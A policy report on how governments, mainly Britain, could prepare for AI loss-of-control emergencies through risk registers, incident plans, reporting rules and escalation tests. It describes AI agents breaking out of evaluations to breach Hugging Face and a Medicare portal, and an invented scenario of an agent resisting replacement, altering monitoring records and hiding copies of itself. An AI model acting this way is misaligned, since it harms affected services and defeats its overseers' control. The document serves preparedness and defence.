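AI first appeared in the register in August 2023. As Tech Monitor reported in *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023), the government described AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute" risks and mentioned misinformation and lost economic competitiveness. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. He wanted the Prime Minister to set up an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council.

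The 2025 edition covered 89 risks, and none of the titles in its contents list mentions AI. AI comes up in a short passage on chronic risks, the long-term pressures that the government now assesses separately. The passage repeats the 2023 examples of misinformation and competitiveness.

The UK government covered AI more fully in its July 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which gives it four pages as one of 26 chronic risks. Officials reviewed evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. They did not score the risks for likelihood, because they considered that method less effective for long-lasting, systemic problems.

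The AI chapter concentrates on the most capable models. It covers biased decisions, poisoned training data, fraud, child abuse imagery, job losses and a possible arms race. It also links AI to two acute risks, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It says AI may develop faster than safety measures, but it does not discuss loss of control. Nearly all its examples involve people misusing AI or being harmed by how others have built or adopted it.

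The government published the 2026 edition on 14 July, and Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented it to Parliament. It lists 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, and still gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk. The government says it continues to monitor AI's effects on the other risks, such as making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

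The changes between the two editions leave no room for a loss-of-control entry. In *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the Cabinet Office announced seven additions and one removal, which takes the total from 89 to 95. The additions that the government has named are enough to fill all seven places:

- cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems;
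- other disruption to data infrastructure, and "digital resilience failure", a mass technology outage like the one that CrowdStrike caused in 2024;
- interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network.

The classified assessment could still include a loss-of-control scenario, because the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public register. That would help the officials who can see it, but not a hospital or cloud company trying to prepare.

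The 2026 edition did add one requirement that could help. Whenever officials update the assessment, each risk's owner must now show how chronic risks, including AI, could cause or worsen that risk. The owner of the water-failure risk, for example, has to consider AI-assisted attacks on a water company. This requires officials across the government to consider AI, but only in relation to risks that already have an owner.

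### The science department's own AI risk register

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including them in *Artificial Intelligence*, his written answer for the Cabinet Office. He said that the government keeps all risks under review and that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which covers national security, defence, the economy and society and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

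The British government has therefore already described what a loss of control might look like. The science department is also a sensible place for the work because it includes the AI Security Institute, the government's centre for testing advanced models. Specialists there can revise a scenario as soon as a test result changes their minds.

But a scenario in a departmental register does not automatically enter the national planning system. Jarvis does not say whether the department uses the national scales, and without a common scale ministers cannot compare loss of control with a pandemic or a power cut when they allocate money and time. He also does not say whether outside experts challenge the scenarios, or whether other departments and local forums see them. If they do not, the health department might never learn that one scenario assumes hospitals lose their computer systems for a month.

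A second written answer adds to the doubt about coordination. A parliamentarian asked what mechanisms coordinate preparedness for loss of control across government. Answering for the science department, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the AI Security Institute's research and a programme that will distribute up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, but he named no committee, plan or exercise. The research may make a loss of control less likely, but it would not establish what the transport department, for example, should do during one.

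The government could use both a specialist register and the national one. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) covers health risks over the next five years and complements the national register with more detail on how each risk would affect health. The science department could write a similar assessment for AI and publish an edited version, while the national register included one summary entry with a score.

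Ministers have since spoken about the danger more openly. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the AI Security Institute believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The government has also promised to prepare better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the pledges had no timetable. Adding AI loss of control to the risk register would be a modest and publicly verifiable way to act on the promise.

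### Choosing a scenario

An entry needs a scenario that is bad enough to matter nationally and still leaves something for a government to do. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a way to choose one. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception and related dangers, reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. It compared them by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm once it has started. It then grouped them into three degrees:

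- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but not enough to count as a national event. Apollo takes its threshold from the economic losses that mark such an event in the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

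The middle degree of loss of control suits a risk register best. A deviation belongs in a company's incident procedures, and strict loss of control leaves nobody to carry out a response plan. Strict loss of control would also get the same impact score as much smaller disasters, because the top score starts at just over 1,000 deaths.

Apollo's upper two degrees leave a gap between them for cases in which an AI system does permanent damage, or remains permanently beyond human control, without killing everyone. This gap matters less for planning than it seems, because a bounded event and something worse could look the same in the first days. In either case, officials would be trying to find the system, limit its access and keep hospitals open.

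Apollo also suggests examining three things outside the model: where people have deployed it, what its tools and connections enable it to do, and what it has permission to do. These make a good checklist for a scenario writer because they replace an argument about how intelligent a future model will be with questions an operator can answer, such as whether an AI agent can change a hospital's software without a person's approval.

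### An illustrative entry

The entry below is invented. It uses the British scales, but the scenario and every figure in it are illustrations and not forecasts.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative draft |
|---|---|
| Title | Loss of control of an AI agent that maintains essential computer systems |
| Owner | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Reasonable worst-case scenario | A cloud company uses an AI agent to maintain software for hospitals, a payments firm and a water company. The agent begins to resist replacement. It alters monitoring records and hides copies of itself on rented servers in two other countries. For six days the company suspects a human intruder. Engineers disconnect customers to stop the spread, and containment takes four weeks. |
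| Impact | 4. About 150 people die, mainly because hospitals delay treatment (3 on the scale for deaths). The cost reaches £5 billion (4 on the scale for cost). Essential services suffer for weeks. |
| Likelihood | Between 2 and 4, with low confidence |
| Assessment period | Two years, with a five-year estimate beside it |
| Variations | The system escapes from a developer abroad; a person releases it deliberately |
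| Capabilities needed | Specialists who can interpret the agent's logs; contacts at developers and cloud companies who answer at any hour; hospitals that can work without the affected systems; a way to check that a system is clean before reconnecting it |

The impact score is the easier of the two to defend, because the register already includes scenarios with similar damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the new entry for a cyberattack on data infrastructure. That entry assumes up to 200 deaths, a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds and a recovery lasting days to weeks, and has an impact score of 3. The invented scenario costs more because the harm lasts longer and affects several sectors, and an expert panel could question each of those assumptions.

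The likelihood score is much harder to set, mainly because no bounded loss of control has happened, so officials cannot count past cases as they can with floods. That alone need not keep the risk off the register, which already scores a nuclear miscalculation between other countries and a pandemic of "disease X", a disease that nobody has yet identified. The UK government gave disease X a likelihood of 5–25% and assumed that up to half the population falls ill. It could plan for the pandemic's effects without knowing which pathogen would cause it.

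Near misses offer some evidence of how likely a loss of control is. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and ITPro reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached outside systems in a separate case. Officials could estimate how often AI systems escape their limits and then ask how often an escape would become a national emergency.

The score depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another serious escape during the assessment period, a 10% chance that it reaches essential services, and then a 10% chance that containment takes weeks. The combined probability is 0.9%, which scores 2. If both 10% figures are instead 30%, the result is 8.1%, which scores 4. Reasonable experts could easily differ by that much, so the draft gives a range.

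A range this wide would not be unusual. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government puts the likelihood of a mass digital outage at 1% to more than 25%, and its impact at moderate to catastrophic. An equally wide range for AI would express the uncertainty more honestly than a single number, but it would help ministers less in setting priorities.

The choice of assessment period can also change the score. If the annual chance of the scenario is 0.3%, the chance is about 0.6% over two years, which scores 2, and about 1.5% over five years, which scores 3. The risk would move up a band just because officials had classified it as an accident instead of a malicious threat. The annual chance is also unlikely to stay constant while AI systems change so quickly. The government uses the shorter period because some threats change fast, and that reason applies to AI at least as strongly as to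 terrorism. But a two-year estimate would miss a danger that only becomes serious in year four, so the draft calls for both estimates.

The method has no category for a system that evades people when nobody intends harm. The scenario resembles an accident because engineers did not build the agent to attack anyone, but the agent hides and adapts to what responders do, as a human intruder might. Apollo allows that the cause could be misalignment, in which the system pursues something people did not want, or ordinary malfunction. Misalignment looks more like an attack and malfunction more like an equipment failure, and investigators may not know at first which one it is.

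The method for malicious risks would fit AI loss of control better if officials replaced its test of "intent" with one of "tendency". Its three tests of intent, capability and vulnerability are close to the tendency, capabilities and opportunity that Bengio and colleagues identified as the factors behind a loss of control. Officials could keep the rest of the method and would not have to decide whether an AI system can intend anything.

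The scenario might also begin abroad, probably in a company that the British government does not regulate. Officials mainly score harm within the UK, so the entry would understate a global disaster. The register can still include foreign sources. Its 2025 edition has separate entries for a nuclear accident in the UK and for radiation from a nuclear site overseas, because British responders cannot repair a foreign reactor. Loss of control at a foreign developer may need a similar entry, in which British officials try to protect the country without access to the AI system.

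### Whether loss of control needs its own entry

The best argument against a new entry is that all-hazards planning only requires the register to cover a representative range of risks. If loss of control led to failed hospital computers, interrupted payments and public fear, existing entries would already cover much of the damage. Each new entry also takes up the time of an owner and an expert panel, and the register already has 95 entries.

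This argument works well for many AI emergencies. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker summarises a 2025 study of British preparedness by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Whittaker's examples of major incidents are disruption to critical infrastructure and misuse by malicious people. The register already has entries for attacks on water, energy, telecommunications and data systems, so a separate entry for each AI-assisted version would add little.

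It works less well for loss of control. Under the register's own rule, officials write an additional scenario for a risk if it would have substantially different impacts or "require significantly different planning". The invented scenario might have similar impacts to a large cyberattack, but the planning would differ significantly because responders would have to find copies of a model, get its developer to interpret its behaviour and delay reconnecting services until specialists had checked them.

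The government currently treats AI as something that worsens other risks. The advantage of this approach is that every department has to think about AI, including those with no specialists. However, each department asks only how AI could aggravate a danger it is already responsible for. The police consider AI-assisted crime and the water department considers AI-assisted sabotage, but no department has to consider an emergency caused by an AI system itself.

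AI can be classed as a chronic risk and still have an acute entry in the register. Britain classes climate change as a chronic risk, but its register has three entries for flooding and others for heatwaves and wildfires, because a long-term trend can produce sudden events. Similarly, the gradual spread of automation and the growth in AI capabilities could stay in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, while a four-week struggle to contain an AI agent would go in the register.

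A linked scenario is a possible compromise. In *National Security*, another written answer, Jarvis (2026) says the government encourages officials to look for linked and compound risks at every update. Officials could add loss of control to the new "digital resilience failure" entry as a variant with a different cause. This would be quicker than creating a standalone risk and would reuse existing work on outages. But the owner of the outage risk might treat the AI as a detail and plan mainly to get the computers running again. A standalone entry is better if the science department is willing to own it.

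Governments can also cover AI loss of control in documents other than a risk register. China lists AI security in its national emergency planning, and a US law requires an assessment of global catastrophic risks. The type of document matters less than whether exercise planners have a scenario, know who is responsible for it and know which capabilities to test.

IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* reports that Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, Britain's national home defence exercise in 2027, will involve ministers and hundreds of officials over several days and include simulated cyber threats. The organisers could use a loss-of-control scenario from the science department before the public risk register has an entry on AI loss of control.

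## Writing an AI incident plan with a lead agency and a trigger

Players in an exercise need a plan to test as well as a scenario, or the exercise will mostly measure how well they improvise. An AI incident plan states in writing who leads, whom officials tell, what starts the response and which actions are available. China has gone furthest in writing AI into its national emergency arrangements. The British government began work on a plan for AI agents in October 2026, Australia has chosen to rely on its general crisis framework, and the United States treats AI mainly as an addition to its cybersecurity procedures.

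### Seven decisions to make before an exercise

Suppose an AI developer calls a ministry late on a Friday to report that one of its agents has been active on other people's servers for several days. The official who answers needs seven decisions to have been made already.

| Decision | What officials should find in the plan | How an exercise can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | One named body, and a deputy in case the incident affects that body | Send the same report to two ministries and see which one takes charge |
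| Notification | Who takes the call at night, and whom that person tells next | Ring the number |
| Trigger | Conditions that an official can check with the facts available in the first hours | Give two officials the same report and compare their decisions |
| Levels of response | Who meets, how often and with what authority at each level | Make the incident worse and see whether anyone raises the level |
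| Technical advice | Named specialists, inside and outside government, with security clearance | Make the first adviser unavailable |
| Public communication | Who speaks, and what they may say before anyone knows the cause | Have a journalist ring before the ministry is ready |
| Stand-down | Who ends the response, and on what evidence | Announce that the problem has stopped, without explaining why |

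People tend to argue most about which agency should lead. Three former insiders discussed Britain's system of lead departments in evidence to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026). Pauline Neville-Jones, a former security minister, recalled that departments would agree on a common line and the lead department's minister would then do something quite different. She still knew of no better arrangement, because each secretary of state is accountable for a department's money. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, defended the system more firmly, saying that departments hold the legal powers and that a government run from one centre might manage only one crisis at a time. Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff in the Cabinet Office, wanted the centre to test departments' assumptions regularly and to take the lead in a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

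Their evidence suggests a two-stage answer for AI. A department with AI specialists could lead while the incident stays within one or two companies, and the Cabinet Office could take over once it disrupts hospitals or payments. The plan would need a written condition for the handover, and an exercise should escalate until that condition is met. The person who takes over also needs to be senior. McGuinness told the committee that as an official he had three powers: he could call a meeting, talk to the Treasury about a department's money, or have the Prime Minister reprimand a minister. Choosing a lead agency will not create legal powers to shut down an AI system.

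### China's four-phase framework

The Chinese leadership issued a new National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plan lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention". In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

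The listing brings AI into a system that already has clear duties. China has run emergency management under one framework since the early 2000s, and its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, from prevention to recovery. But the listing only names AI as something to monitor. It falls well short of an AI incident plan and does not settle who would take charge if a Chinese company lost control of a model.

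TC260, a national standards committee, provides more of the detail. It published draft guidance on emergencies in generative AI services in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, taken from an existing national standard, and four levels of severity. It covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. The table compares TC260's advice to companies with some of the measures Zhang and colleagues propose.

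| Phase | TC260's advice to AI service providers | What Zhang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in preparedness before an emergency | Set capability thresholds with matching safeguards; open reporting channels between developers and authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously, with automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of a model | Test models regularly for dangerous capabilities; have computing providers watch for AI systems that copy themselves |
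| Response and rescue | Act swiftly on emergencies | Suspend or restrict access to dangerous models; report to regulators, the public or both |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess their own response afterwards | Hold reviews that do not assign blame; run regular tabletops on past incidents and near misses |

The guide explains what a provider should watch for and how to grade an incident. A government that copied it would still have to decide which ministry receives the provider's report and what that ministry does next.

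Zhang and colleagues see a different gap in China's rules, which require pre-release assessments and incident reports but mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures. The national standard for generative AI services covers 31 categories of risk. A February 2024 draft went further, telling providers to pay attention to long-term risks such as AI systems that replicate themselves, write malware or help to make biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for such capabilities before release, and every leading developer to have a frontier safety policy that commits it in advance to particular safeguards if a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

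Their remedy is mostly preventive. They compare it to building codes that stop fires from starting, rather than to fire escapes, and acknowledge that it mainly covers the first two phases. It also depends on companies keeping their commitments. None of the three Chinese companies that promised such a policy at the 2024 Seoul summit had published one, and in February 2026 the American developer Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

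Capability thresholds could still be useful in a crisis plan. If a company has to tell the government when a model crosses a threshold for cyberattacks, officials can move to a higher state of readiness before anyone is harmed. They could check the contact list and brief the duty staff that week.

Chinese authorities had some practice in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. The industry ministry's vulnerability database also published a warning, central regulators restricted the agent in state-owned firms and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to shut down anything that behaved abnormally. Zhang and colleagues stress that this fell well short of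 a catastrophe. The episode suggests China can restrict a tool quickly through existing channels. But several bodies acted, and a tabletop exercise would be a good way to find out which of them would be in charge if warnings and restrictions failed.

### The plan proposed for Australia

In *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, published by Open Forum, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian policy charity Good Ancestors call China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. That gives China too much credit, because its national plan contains little on AI, but they are right that Australia has less. They ask the Australian government to write a dedicated AI crisis plan and to name AI incidents as a category in its Crisis Management Framework, which assigns a leader and a plan to each hazard.

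Grundy and Sadler expect that without an AI incident plan, officials would fall back on the arrangements for cyber incidents, under which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. The framework defines a cyber incident by its effect on the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. They give two examples that fall outside this definition. A chatbot that guides someone through making a biological weapon has not breached any system, and when a model copies itself and evades its operator, the harm comes from the model's own behaviour. In either case, the cyber arrangements could bring in the wrong people and give them the wrong instructions.

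The proposed plan deals with several of the seven decisions:

- AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts would get to know the National Coordination Mechanism, the government's forum for managing a crisis, before they needed it.
- Officials and companies would agree in advance who may authorise each response, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or isolating affected systems. They would also work out what else might stop working, since an essential service could depend on the model.
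- Diplomats and defence officials would have lines of communication abroad, especially to the United States, because the model and the company would probably be there.
- The National Emergency Management Agency would include AI in its exercise programme, with scenarios that spread across several sectors.

Grundy and Sadler also want the government to review its critical infrastructure law so that it clearly covers large providers of AI computing. Their article has less on triggers and levels of response and does not propose a lead minister.

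The government took a more cautious position in its National AI Plan of December 2025. According to Grundy and Sadler, it committed to handling AI incidents within the existing crisis framework and was still evaluating how AI harms fit there. This is a reasonable starting point, since a new category adds little if it duplicates an old one, but the approach should be judged by whether the evaluation leads to named responsibilities.

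A 2026 case supported only part of the argument for a separate plan. An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed private data. Unauthorised access to data is a breach of confidentiality, so the incident fits the cyber definition well, and the response could have begun under the cyber arrangements. They would have been less useful for finding out why the agent did it and whether it was doing the same elsewhere, because only the developer could answer those questions. Australia might get most of the benefit by adding an AI annex to its cyber plan, with the developers' contact details and the agreed responses, and reserving a separate plan for incidents that don't involve a break-in.

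### Britain's work on AI agents

On 12 October 2026 the British government announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle, so officials will need new expertise. The release also names loss of control as a risk from which hospitals and utilities may need better legal protection.

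The AI minister told Parliament the same day that he wants officials to be able to diagnose an incident fast, limit the danger and help anyone it has harmed (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The National Cyber Security Centre, the culture and digital department, and the AI Security Institute are working with the government on the plans. This is progress since March, when a minister who was asked about preparing for loss of control across government had no plan to cite. But Narayan called the work "first steps", gave no completion date and did not identify a lead agency. He made the statement from the Cabinet Office, but the science department had answered the March question and kept the AI risk register, so anyone planning an exercise should first find out who holds that register now.

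The AI Security Institute (AISI) is an obvious source of technical advice because it has more than 100 specialists. It should not be the only one, because it has caused an incident itself. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. Investigators counted 19 such actions. Staff did well to contain the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but during that hour the government's main AI advisers were busy with their own emergency, and a minister who wanted an independent opinion would have had to go elsewhere.

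Attackers hacked the Department for Work and Pensions on 27 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the hack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). He said the government had been ready for the scenario and had used "a well-rehearsed plan". The department took down some online services as a precaution, and the government said welfare and pension payments were unaffected.

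This is encouraging evidence that rehearsal helps, although Burnham was judging his own government's performance while investigations continued. It is weaker evidence of readiness for a loss of control over AI. Staff could defend a ministry against an attack sped up by AI much as they would against any intruder, but they would need different instructions if the ministry's own AI agent began to resist its operators.

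Burnham then announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also ordered a review of lessons from the attack and another of every department's cyber defences. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance already reports to Burnham. The new committee could settle disputes between departments and order them to finish the incident plan. It cannot take calls from developers outside office hours, so the government still needs to give someone that job.

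### Federal arrangements in the United States

A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, gave the US Justice Department the lead in investigating significant cyber incidents and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping victims. That arrangement assumes there is an attacker to pursue and a victim to assist. If people lost control of an AI system, officials would also have to deal with its developer, whose help they would need to stop the system from doing more damage.

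The AI Action Plan of July 2025 builds on the cyber arrangements. It calls for incident-response doctrine to cover AI and proposes changes to the playbooks of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which has already run an AI exercise with companies. Under the changes, security chiefs in federal agencies would consult their AI chiefs and CAISI, the government's testing centre, when an incident involved AI. Response teams would also get suitable standards and equipment.

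There is little public evidence that agencies have carried this out in full. In November 2025, CNAS was still asking for AI companies to help with the playbooks. A finished playbook would list contacts at the main developers, state when to call CAISI, and name the agency that leads if an AI system is causing harm without a human intruder.

### How reports reach government

A trigger cannot work until somebody tells the government what has happened. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. Developers normally have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

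The office is a sensible choice because its staff already know how to alert other agencies at any hour. The law requires it to review developers' reports and allows it to pass them to the governor or the federal government, but doesn't require anyone to start a response when a report arrives. A state exercise could begin with a realistic report and test whether the office passes it on.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text. Zhang and colleagues report a 72-hour reporting limit and a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California. New York put its AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, a regulator, so officials there would need a procedure for passing urgent reports to the state's emergency managers.

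The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI ties the deadline for reporting an incident to the type of harm. In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. The government is also considering whether to require reports of near misses involving AI. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that even this duty might apply only to operators of essential services, as the victims, and not to AI companies.

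The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why it matters who has to report. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role on 20 July. The last column of the table assumes that each rule was in force and covered the attack, which is doubtful for most of them.

| Rule | Who reports | Time limit | Latest date in the Hugging Face case |
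|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill, serious attacks | The attacked organisation | 24 hours | 17 July |
| California, imminent danger to life | AI developer | 24 hours | 21 July |
| New York, safety incidents | AI developer | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breaches | AI developer | 5 days | 25 July |
| California, other critical incidents | AI developer | 15 days | 4 August |

The victim's report would have come first, but without the most important fact, that the attacker was an AI system. The developer's report would have included that fact but come at least four days later. A government therefore needs both kinds of report and someone to compare them. Even under the strictest deadline for developers, the report would have come eight days after the attack ended, because the deadline runs from discovery. Better monitoring by developers would have saved more time than a shorter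 deadline.

Reporting rules can also fail because they require harm before an incident must be reported. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The EU AI Act has a similar condition for nearly all the events it classes as serious. Yet a developer whose weights are stolen will probably never see what the thief does with them. SB 53 requires a report without confirmed harm only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. In the Hugging Face case, a lawyer could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had merely escaped its notice.

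Numerical thresholds can miss harmful incidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach affecting 10,000 people could do real harm and still fall far below that threshold. They prefer the approach in EU rules for banks, which classify an incident as major using several lower thresholds that an official can check on the first day, such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or an effect on two member states.

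### A test for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues designed a test for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They took features from rules on epidemics, banking, aviation and nuclear accidents and arranged eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause? Assessors record how confident they are. They drop the case if AI played no part.
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for instance for military systems? The test has no exclusions of its own and follows existing law.
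3. Has a model helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, have its weights leaked, or has the developer lost control of it? Any of these leads to escalation at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, assessors treat them as a group.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
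6. Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had consequences in others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate. An incident gets this result if it meets the third criterion or combines severe harm with spread across borders. "Alert" means governments should share information or offer help, typically after a near miss. "Discard" means no international response is needed.

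The third criterion is the most valuable for a national plan because officials can act on it before anyone has confirmed harm. It is modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado give two reasons for acting so early: there is little time to intervene, and no single organisation can see the whole path from the first warning to the eventual harm.

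Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten incidents, of which five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". It worked best on sudden, serious events in which AI had a clear role, such as a state-backed spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Three of the other results show where officials should be careful.

- An AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Gomez and colleagues class this as a loss-of-control case, but it produced only an alert, although loss of developer control is supposed to cause immediate escalation. The criterion needs a sharper definition before two officials could be expected to apply it in the same way.
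- In a flood of fake sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, no single type of harm reached level 4 on the numerical scale. The case still came out as "escalate" because assessors considered the images together. Someone stricter might have decided otherwise.
- Assessors discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That is risky in an emergency, when the cause is often the last thing to become clear.

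The test also works poorly for harm that has no starting point. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on the presence of such harm would never switch off. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise instead, as banks do with fraud losses. In most governments, a health or consumer regulator would do this monitoring, and the emergency plan would be used only if there were a sudden jump.

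### Two 2026 incidents as test cases

The Hugging Face attack began inside an OpenAI cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. ITPro reports that the agents gained access to Hugging Face's production database. *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) dates the Australian case to June 2026. In LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*, Narayan relays the Australian government's position that it knows of no access to personal medical records and has no evidence of a wider compromise.

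| Criterion | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Unconfirmed on 16 July, probable on 20 July | Yes, an OpenAI agent |
| 2. Exclusion | None | None |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Probably, because agents left their test environment and acted without permission | Probably, because an agent acted outside its developer's control |
| 4. Shared root cause | Possibly with the Medicare case | Possibly with the Hugging Face attack a few weeks later |
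| 5. Harm | Breach of a company's data, probably below level 4 | Access to private data, probably below level 4 |
| 6. International containment | Debatable, since two companies could do most of the work | Yes, with a developer in one country and a government victim in another |
| 7. Permanent damage across borders | No clear evidence | No clear evidence |
| 8. Near miss | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Escalate, or alert if criterion 3 does not apply | Escalate, or alert if criterion 3 does not apply |

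Both results depend on what "loss of developer control" means. If it covers any agent that acts outside its permitted environment, both cases warrant escalation. If the developer must also be unable to stop the agent, they may warrant only an alert, since OpenAI could shut down its own evaluation once it knew what was happening. A national plan should use the broader meaning for its lowest level of response, where a false alarm leads only to a few phone calls, and the narrower one for its highest.

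The timing of escalation matters more here than the final classification. The Hugging Face attack was public on 16 July, but an assessor who didn't know of OpenAI's part in it would have stopped at the first criterion, as with the ricin plot. Four days later, the same assessor would have learned of OpenAI's part and escalated the case. The plan could avoid that delay by letting a suspicion of AI involvement trigger the lowest level of response. Officials could then have asked each major developer on 16 July whether its agents had been active on Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI might have checked its records sooner.

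The Medicare case raises the harder question of whether others could have been warned before the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare breach happened in June, and the attack began on 11 July. An early alert that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website would have given other developers and governments a reason to check how well they had isolated their own agents. Whether anyone could have sent one in time depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach and when it told the Australian government. LBC's report gives neither date, and any official review should publish both. Collins also reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations. If many of their cases had the same cause, the fourth criterion would require officials to assess them as one large incident, possibly with a higher severity than any had alone.

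AISI's staff spotted the data leaving their systems during the evaluation and contained the incident within about an hour. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents. The two incidents differed greatly in scale, so the times are not a fair measure of competence, but they show exercise designers what to record: how long players take to notice the incident, identify the system, tell the government and contain the incident. A plan can set a target time for each step.

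### Deciding when the emergency is over

Gomez and colleagues' seventh criterion offers a guide to when officials should end their response to an AI incident, because it separates recovery into four layers. Responders first contain the incident, then restore control over the AI system, repair the affected technology, and finally deal with the effects on society, such as lost public trust. A government could lower its level of response after each layer and name the person who confirms that the layer is complete. Technical specialists would have to confirm that control has been restored, since an AI system may be quiet without being under control.

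Officials' public statements should follow the same order. The Australian statement on Medicare is a reasonable model, because a phrase such as "no evidence of wider compromise" leaves room for later discoveries. A minister who announces after containment that everything is safe may have to withdraw the claim once the specialists finish.

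## Legal powers to act on an AI system in an emergency

An incident plan can include an official's order for a data centre to disconnect an AI system, but the data centre does not have to obey unless a law authorises the order. Officials can rehearse only what somebody may lawfully do, so exercise designers should list the relevant legal power beside every action in the plan. During a tabletop exercise, a player who announces a shutdown should have to tell a government lawyer which law allows it, who must sign the order and how long that will take. If nobody knows, the exercise has revealed a missing legal power before a real emergency, when there is still time to create it.

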